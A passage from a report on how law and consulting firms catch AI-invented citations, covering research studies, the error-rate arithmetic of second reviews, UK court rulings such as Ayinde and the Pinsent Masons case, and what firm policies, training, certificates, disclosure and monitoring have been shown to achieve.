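*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom had GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better answers. The researchers also chose a business problem on which GPT-4 was likely to mislead consultants, and those who had it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

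In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues had law students complete six legal tasks using OpenAI's o1-preview, vLex's research assistant Vincent AI, or no AI. Both tools improved productivity on most tasks. Work done with o1-preview contained more hallucinations than work done without AI, while work done with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, contained about as many. This is encouraging for firms that connect their assistants to a good legal database. Both this experiment and the one with consultants used models that are now old, and a task that misled GPT-4 in 2023 may be easy for current models. The consultants' tendency to follow a convincing wrong answer is less likely to have changed.

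Making the check compulsory does not guarantee that people do it properly. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory verification can become a formality, or even make people more attached to a mistaken view. Labelling drafts as human or AI work is also an uncertain remedy. In an experiment on scientific writing, *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), experts made a different number of edits depending on whether the stated author was a human or an AI.

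Opponents do not reliably catch what a firm misses. A federal judge in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight faulty authorities or quotations in a motion by IBSpot.com, then waited for the other side's response. It pointed out only one of them, a quotation that did not exist, though the opponents may have noticed others and decided not to mention them.

These studies show when people check less, but none gives the share of false citations that a trained reviewer finds in an AI draft. A firm could measure this by planting a few false citations in internal drafts and counting how many its reviewers catch.

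### What a second check adds

Suppose an assistant gets 1 percent of citations wrong and a document has 40 citations. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.99 to the 40th power, or about 67 percent, so the chance of at least one wrong citation is about 33 percent.

If a reviewer catches 90 percent of false citations, one citation in 1,000 is still false, and the chance that the document contains at least one false citation falls to about 4 percent. A second, independent reviewer who also catches 90 percent reduces that chance to about 0.4 percent. The table applies these rates to a firm that produces 1,000 such documents a year and compares an independent second review with two weaker kinds of second check.

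| Review | False citations left | Documents with at least one, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 331 |
| One check that catches 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 39 |
| The same, then an independent check that catches 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
| The same, then a check that catches half of what is left | 1 in 2,000 | 20 |
| The same, then a reader who rechecks one citation in ten | About 1 in 1,100 | 36 |

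The last row represents a partner who trusts the associate's cite check. The partner may be as skilled as the associate and catch 90 percent of the errors in the citations they open. But the partner opens only four of the 40 citations and so catches only 9 percent of the errors that remain, which makes the document barely safer than it was after the associate's review.

A second check may also add little if it misses the same errors as the first. Two lawyers who check only that a case exists will both miss a false description of its contents. In *Lacey*, three lawyers swore to the same wrong volume number, apparently because they had worked from one list. Adding a second AI model has the same limitation. Demir halved the wrong citations by accepting a model's answer only if a different type of model agreed, whereas an independent check that caught 90 percent of them would have left one in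 ten.

The 1 percent rate is only an assumption. Liu and colleagues found rates from 1.23 to 6.57 percent for GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which would put the chance of at least one invented citation in an unchecked document between about 39 and 93 percent. The calculation also treats errors as independent, but in practice they cluster. Morgan & Morgan's tool produced eight invented citations in one filing. If a firm's errors are concentrated in a few documents, fewer documents will contain any, but those that do will contain many more. A reviewer who finds one false citation should therefore recheck all the others.

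### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Vendors say their tools save a lot of time. *Legal Tech Cuts Law Firm Research Hours by 80%* (Blake, 2026) reports that Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel Legal can cut the research for a piece of litigation from 17–28 hours to 3–5.5 hours. These figures deserve caution because they appear on an AI news site alongside a study that Thomson Reuters paid for.

If a lawyer takes ten minutes to open each source, compare any quotation and read enough to judge the claim, checking 40 citations takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. If the vendor's figures leave this out, a full check would use up about a third to a half of the time saved, and a second independent check of the same length would leave a saving of about one to nine hours. This comparison slightly understates the time AI saves, because research done by hand needs a cite check too, though a lawyer who found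 the cases by reading them has already done much of the work of judging what they support.

At $300 an hour, a full check of 40 citations costs $2,000. Under the 1 percent assumption, the first check lowers the chance of a false citation by about 29 percentage points, so it pays for itself if a document with a false citation costs the firm and its client more than about $7,000 on average. The second check lowers the chance by only about 3.5 points, so it pays for itself only if that average cost exceeds about $57,000.

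Many false citations go unnoticed and cost nothing, which lowers the average cost. A few are very expensive, like those in *Lacey*, which led to a $31,100 sanction. One full check is therefore easy to justify for anything that goes to a court or to a client who will rely on it. A second makes sense mainly when a great deal of money, or someone's liberty, depends on the document.

Firms can reduce the cost of review by using software to look up citations and compare quotations. This costs very little; the models in Demir's test all cost less than a dollar per 1,000 questions. People can then spend their time on flagged citations and on whether each source supports the claim. A second reader usually makes the best use of an hour by reading the five or six authorities that the argument depends on, without seeing the first reviewer's notes.

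## Firm policies, training and disclosure, and whether they work

Most of the firms in these cases already had a rule that would have prevented the failure if staff had followed it. Sullivan & Cromwell told its lawyers to trust nothing, Deloitte had a policy on telling clients about its use of AI, and KPMG's guidelines required staff to verify sources. The case for a policy should therefore include a documented failure that it would have prevented and some evidence that it changes what people do.

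### What the High Court asked for in *Ayinde*

The leading English ruling on false citations is the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank*, which Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson gave on 6 June 2025. In the first case, lawyers for a homeless man suing a London council cited five cases that did not exist, and the law centre acting for him failed to produce copies when the council asked for them. Another judge had referred the second case, a claim against a bank, over similar concerns.

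The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and that lawyers who rely on a colleague's research have the same duty. The barrister in the first case argued that the legal principles she stated were sound even though the citations were wrong, but the court said this missed the point. It also said that any lack of access to paid databases did little to excuse her, because the National Archives publishes judgments online for free.

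The judges demanded "practical and effective measures" from regulators and from leaders such as managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Senior judges fire warning over misuse of AI before courts*. They left the choice of measures to the profession, but said that guidance alone was insufficient and that in future hearings about lawyers' conduct the court would ask whether leaders had met their responsibilities.

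The first results were poor. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, issued guidance, but in November 2025 the Upper Tribunal reported a considerable increase in fictitious authorities in immigration cases during the second half of the year. By late October 2026, a barrister's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the UK. Neither the increase nor the count proves that *Ayinde* had no effect, since more lawyers were using AI and judges had learned what to look for.

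### Pinsent Masons: two wrong letters from an internal tool

Pinsent Masons, an international law firm, was asking the Insolvency and Companies Court in London for a block transfer, an order that moves a group of insolvency cases from one office-holder to another. In a letter of 30 March 2026, it cited Rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Judge lambasts two-time artificial intelligence misuse by global firm Pinsent Masons*. Judge Mark Mullen, who knew that chapter of the rules, was surprised by the citation. He checked the official text and found no such provision.

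He asked the firm to explain. On 14 April it replied that the wording was a "summary conclusion" of a couple of rules, which astonished him, according to City AM's *Top City law firm slammed for ‘misleading’ AI letters sent to court*. A junior lawyer had used AI for the second letter too. By the hearing in May, the applicants had different solicitors and Pinsent Masons had its own barrister, according to the High Court's *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026).

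Mullen found that the junior had "almost entirely outsourced the thinking process" and that a partner and another solicitor had failed to supervise, the Law Gazette reported. He meant his ruling as a public admonishment. The firm apologised and referred itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates English solicitors. The Law Society of Ireland's *Pinsents’ botched AI use sparks dependency alarm* (2026) describes the tool as an internal AI system, so it was probably an in-house assistant, though the firm may not have built it.

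A list of approved tools would not have helped, because the junior apparently used one the firm provided. The junior ignored the tool's warnings, and the senior lawyers who signed off the letters did not know that anyone had used AI, according to New Law Journal's *NLJ this week* (2026). Requiring juniors to tell supervisors when they use AI might have led someone to look up the rule, but the supervisors should have done that anyway.

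The second letter was the more avoidable failure. Once a judge has questioned a source, a lawyer from outside the team should open it before the firm replies. This takes a few minutes and would also have helped in *Lacey*, where the lawyers resubmitted a brief that still contained AI errors.

The case also suggests that ordinary supervision works poorly for AI drafts. A partner often judges a junior's work partly by how it reads, and clumsy prose can be a sign of weak research. According to New Law Journal, Mullen observed that the tool could write like a clever person even when the content was false or badly misleading. Yet much supervision in law firms still looks as it did before AI, according to Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026). An earlier Legal Futures article, *Why law firms are getting AI supervision wrong* (2026), argues that the profession has misunderstood the nature of language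 model output and needs a change of culture. Showing supervisors the source beside each claim would be a more concrete change.

Mason points out in *Training officers of the court in the age of AI* that most earlier English cases involved individuals using AI without much oversight. Mason sees the Pinsent Masons case as a failure of human judgement more than of technology. That is fair about the second letter but less so about the first, because a firm's tool could check a rule number against the official legislation before showing it to anyone.

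### Training, and the partner who used AI to pass an AI test

Before their AI errors became public, Morgan & Morgan, Sullivan & Cromwell and Deloitte had all trained staff to check AI output. These cases show that training is not enough, but they are weak evidence that it is useless, because the errors that trained staff catch go unreported. None of the three firms has published evidence that its training reduced errors.

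Course completion figures are easy for firms to report but may mean little, as a case at KPMG Australia shows. In February 2026, The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* reported that the firm had fined an unnamed partner A$10,000 for using AI to cheat on an internal course about AI. The report is credible because the firm's chief executive, Andrew Yates, discussed the problem on the record with the *Australian Financial Review* and said that "some people breach our policy", as quoted in City AM's *KPMG partner fined for using AI to cheat on internal training*.

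The partner, a registered company auditor, took the course in July 2025. Participants were advised to download a reference manual, and the partner broke the firm's rules by uploading it to an AI tool to answer an exam question. According to International Accounting Bulletin, internal monitoring detected this in August, and after an investigation the firm took the fine from the partner's future income. The partner also had to retake the test. HRD's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach* reports that the firm had identified 28 cases of AI-related misconduct in that financial year.

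Without the monitoring, the partner would presumably have counted as trained, because completion rates include everyone who finishes the course, even those who used AI to answer for them. Sullivan & Cromwell's rule on access to AI tools also relies on course completion.

This kind of cheating predates chatbots. Ho reports in *U.S. Audit Regulator Disciplines KPMG Australia for Cheating by its Auditors* that the US audit regulator fined the firm $450,000 in 2021 after its auditors cheated on internal tests. KPMG Australia therefore had a particular reason to monitor its exams, and other firms may have cheating they haven't detected.

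Giving the model the right document to answer from was a fairly competent use of AI. The test was partly at fault, because a model given the manual could pass it. A better test would give staff an AI draft containing several false citations and ask them to find and correct each one. Staff might use software for part of that too, but the test would at least measure the skill that was lacking in Wyoming.

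### Signing for each citation

The most specific measure since *Ayinde* is the Upper Tribunal's revised form for judicial review claims. A lawyer who files a claim must now confirm in a statement of truth that each authority exists, can be found using the citation, and supports the point it is cited for. If a citation proves false, the lawyer who signed should ordinarily expect to be referred to their regulator.

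An ordinary signature already makes a lawyer responsible for a document, as in the Wyoming case. The new statement is better because a lawyer who has only looked up the case names cannot honestly sign it. Its third part covers errors like the one in Delaware, where the corrected brief cited a real case for something the case did not decide. Consultancies could ask a named person to sign the same statement for a report's references, though no court requires it.

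One of the tribunal's own cases shows how a certificate can fail. Zubair Rasheed was the compliance officer of City Law Practice, responsible for seeing that the firm followed its regulator's rules. A claim in his name cited four authorities that the judge could not match to the references given. One seemed to be a garbled version of the judge's own earlier decision. Rasheed said his brother, a very junior caseworker, had drafted the arguments, and that another colleague, whom he could not name, would have completed the form and signed it with Rasheed's name.

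The new statement came after that form, but it would be just as worthless if a colleague could sign it for him. A firm can reduce this risk by making the certifier log in personally and attach the passage that supports each citation. The attachments would also give a partner something to inspect, which Morgan & Morgan's click box does not.

The tribunal referred Rasheed to the SRA. It held that a supervisor who lets a junior's false citation through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check their own work, because the supervisor has also failed to help the junior develop. This gives partners a strong reason to open the cited sources. The tribunal does not appear to have published figures on whether false citations fell after it changed the form.

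### What people must declare to a court

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, consulted in 2026 on declarations of AI use. Its final report in October made 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The committee that writes court rules has not yet drafted the proposed practice direction.

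| Who | What the Council recommends |
|---|---|
| Witnesses of fact | Declare that AI has not generated or influenced the substance of their statement |
| Expert witnesses | Declare where AI has generated or influenced the substance of their report, with enough detail for others to test it |
| Lawyers, for their written arguments | No general declaration, and no general duty to name the tool |

It makes sense to treat witness statements and legal arguments differently. A witness statement should be in the witness's own words, and a model that tidies the wording may change the evidence. Whether a legal argument is right doesn't depend on who drafted it, and the opponent can look up the law. The Civil Justice Council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), also exempted uses such as transcription and spell checking, so that the declaration doesn't appear on every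 document.

The line may be hard to draw in practice. Lawyers told Law360 that even routine preparation and research might count as "influencing" a statement (*Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*). The rule for experts could matter a good deal to consultants and accountants, who often give expert evidence and may have used their firm's assistant to prepare it. One judge has already told experts to be open about using AI (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*).

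For lawyers, the Council relied on existing duties, with a practice direction to clarify them and explain the sanctions. It also asked regulators to explore joint guidance and include AI in professional training, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). This part of the answer is underwhelming, given that the *Ayinde* judges had found guidance insufficient. But a general declaration of AI use by lawyers would probably have done little in *Ayinde* or at Pinsent Masons, because the judge would have known that AI was involved but the false authority would still have been in the document.

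People should disclose AI use to the Caribbean Court of Justice if it asks, and explain how they confirmed the output, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*. The court does not require disclosure in every case. The explanation is more useful than the disclosure, because a lawyer who did no checking will struggle to give one.

Any such rule depends on people knowing when they have used AI. In the Upper Tribunal's other case, the judges asked Tahir Mohammed of TMF Immigration Lawyers whether AI was used to help draft a document citing an invented case, *Horleston*. He denied it "unequivocally", but later said he could not rule it out and that his best guess was that he had clicked on Google's AI Mode by accident. When the judges put the same question to Google's AI in slightly different ways, it named different panels of judges who had supposedly decided *Horleston*.

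### What clients learn from disclosure

Disclosure lets clients ask who checked a report that a model helped prepare, refuse to let certain documents into the tool, or pay for a closer review. Clients need disclosure more than a court does because they seldom have an opposing party to find the mistakes.

The objection to disclosure is that it turns into boilerplate. If a firm uses its assistant on nearly every engagement and says so in a standard sentence, clients can't tell from that sentence which reports were carefully checked. The firm might even start to treat the sentence as a substitute for checking. Deloitte's revised report also showed that an accurate disclosure can still point readers to the wrong tool.

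Each argument is right about a different kind of disclosure. The Council's test for experts, which is whether they give enough detail for others to scrutinise the work, would serve clients well too. For instance, a consultancy could write that its assistant had completed the reference list and that a named manager had then opened every source. A client could check that claim by asking the manager for three of the sources, and the firm would be uncomfortable making it if nobody had opened them.

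Clients can also set limits in the contract, such as a list of tools that may handle their documents. Deloitte's client had approved an AI system for analysing code, but staff used ChatGPT and MyAssist on the references. A clause confining AI to the approved system would have made that a clear breach of contract, and might have prevented it if staff had known about the clause. The clause would work better if the firm's software enforced it automatically when someone opened the engagement. Such limits mainly protect confidentiality, though, since an approved tool can still invent a source.

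### Whether bans push staff to public chatbots

A ban on public chatbots reduces exposure as long as people obey it. McKinsey has a narrow ban of this kind. Staff may enter confidential client data only into Lilli, which they can use instead of a public chatbot.

TMF's policy shows that a ban on AI for one task can leave client information exposed through another. The firm did not allow AI for legal arguments, where it might invent law, but occasionally used it for administrative work such as summarising decision letters. Mohammed therefore put letters from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and his own draft emails to clients into ChatGPT.

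After the tribunal's inquiry, TMF told staff not to use any AI tool for any work. The ban is hard to follow literally because ordinary search engines include AI. When Rasheed told the judges that his staff had no way to use AI, the judges replied that anyone with access to Google has access to AI. He had not warned his staff about using a public search engine for legal research.

Critics of bans argue that staff who find AI useful will turn to public chatbots on their own phones, where the firm cannot see what they enter. This is plausible, especially if the firm offers no alternative, but the tribunal's cases contain no evidence that a ban drove anyone to a public tool. An approved tool does not guarantee good work either, as Pinsent Masons found. The sensible rule is to keep client information out of public tools, provide a secure one, and check the output of both in the same way.

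Unapproved use is hard to measure. A firm's monitoring covers only its own computers and network, and a staff survey depends on people admitting they broke a rule, so both are likely to undercount it. None of the firms in these cases appears to have published a survey of its own staff.

### Monitoring, sampling and near misses

KPMG Australia's monitoring is the only one of these practices with a public record of catching breaches. It detected the partner's upload within about a month. But software can easily recognise an upload during an exam, and the 28 cases do not show that monitoring improves work for clients. A firm could monitor client work more directly by recording whether anyone opened each cited source before a document went out. Opening a source does not prove that someone read it, but if a document had 40 citations and nobody had opened any of the sources, the firm would have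 good reason to question the author.

A firm can estimate how often its reviews fail by rechecking a sample of finished work. Suppose it issues 1,000 documents a year and 4 percent still contain a false citation after review. If someone outside the teams that produced them fully rechecks 50 documents chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one with a false citation is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87 percent. The firm would then know it had a problem, but the sample would include on average only two of the 40 bad documents. Sampling would therefore stop very few errors, and none if it took place after release.

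A near miss is an error that someone catches before it does harm, such as an invented case that an associate finds the day before filing. If staff report near misses, the firm can warn other teams and see which tools and tasks lead to errors. Records of who drafted what matter for the same reason. Rasheed suggested that his brother had worked on two, three or four other cases but could not be sure. The judges asked to see the firm's spreadsheet of who had worked on what, but it had no entry for the case before them. They thought his brother had probably worked on other files they could not identify, perhaps with more false citations.

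People will not report near misses if they expect to be punished for them. The tribunal decided not to refer Mohammed to his regulators, but only because he had already reported himself. A firm can be more lenient about errors in work it has not yet released, for example by promising not to discipline anyone who reports one. None of the firms in these cases appears to have published such a scheme.

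### Which practices have evidence behind them

In the table, "tested" means that events or measurements have given a practice a real chance to fail. Four practices meet this loose standard, and three of them have failed at least once.

| Practice | Status | Failure it might have stopped | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of use | Tested on exams only | Cheating at KPMG Australia | Caught breaches, but nothing is known about its effect on client work |
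| Required training | Tested, with failures | None that can be shown | False sources at three firms that had trained their staff |
| Approved tools and access blocks | Tested, with failures | TMF's client documents in ChatGPT | K&L Gates' block held, but errors came from another firm; Pinsent Masons' internal tool misled its user |
| A responsible lawyer's signature | Tested, with failures | Morgan & Morgan's invented cases | Signers in Wyoming had not read the document |
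| A certificate for each citation | Only plausible | The false authorities in *Ayinde* | No published figures since the tribunal changed its form |
| Specific disclosure to clients | Only plausible | Deloitte Australia's invented books | Deloitte's staff broke the firm's existing policy |
| Limits set by clients | Only plausible | Deloitte's use of tools its client had not approved | None |
| Sampling of finished work | Only plausible | Repeated errors across Sullivan & Cromwell's documents | Arithmetic only |
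| Reporting of errors and near misses | Only plausible | Pinsent Masons' second letter | None |

Firms could test several of the practices that are so far only plausible with little effort. A large firm might introduce the signed certificate in a randomly chosen half of its teams, then test all the teams with planted false citations. If the teams with the certificate found no more of them after three months, the firm would know that the certificate wasn't helping staff catch false citations.
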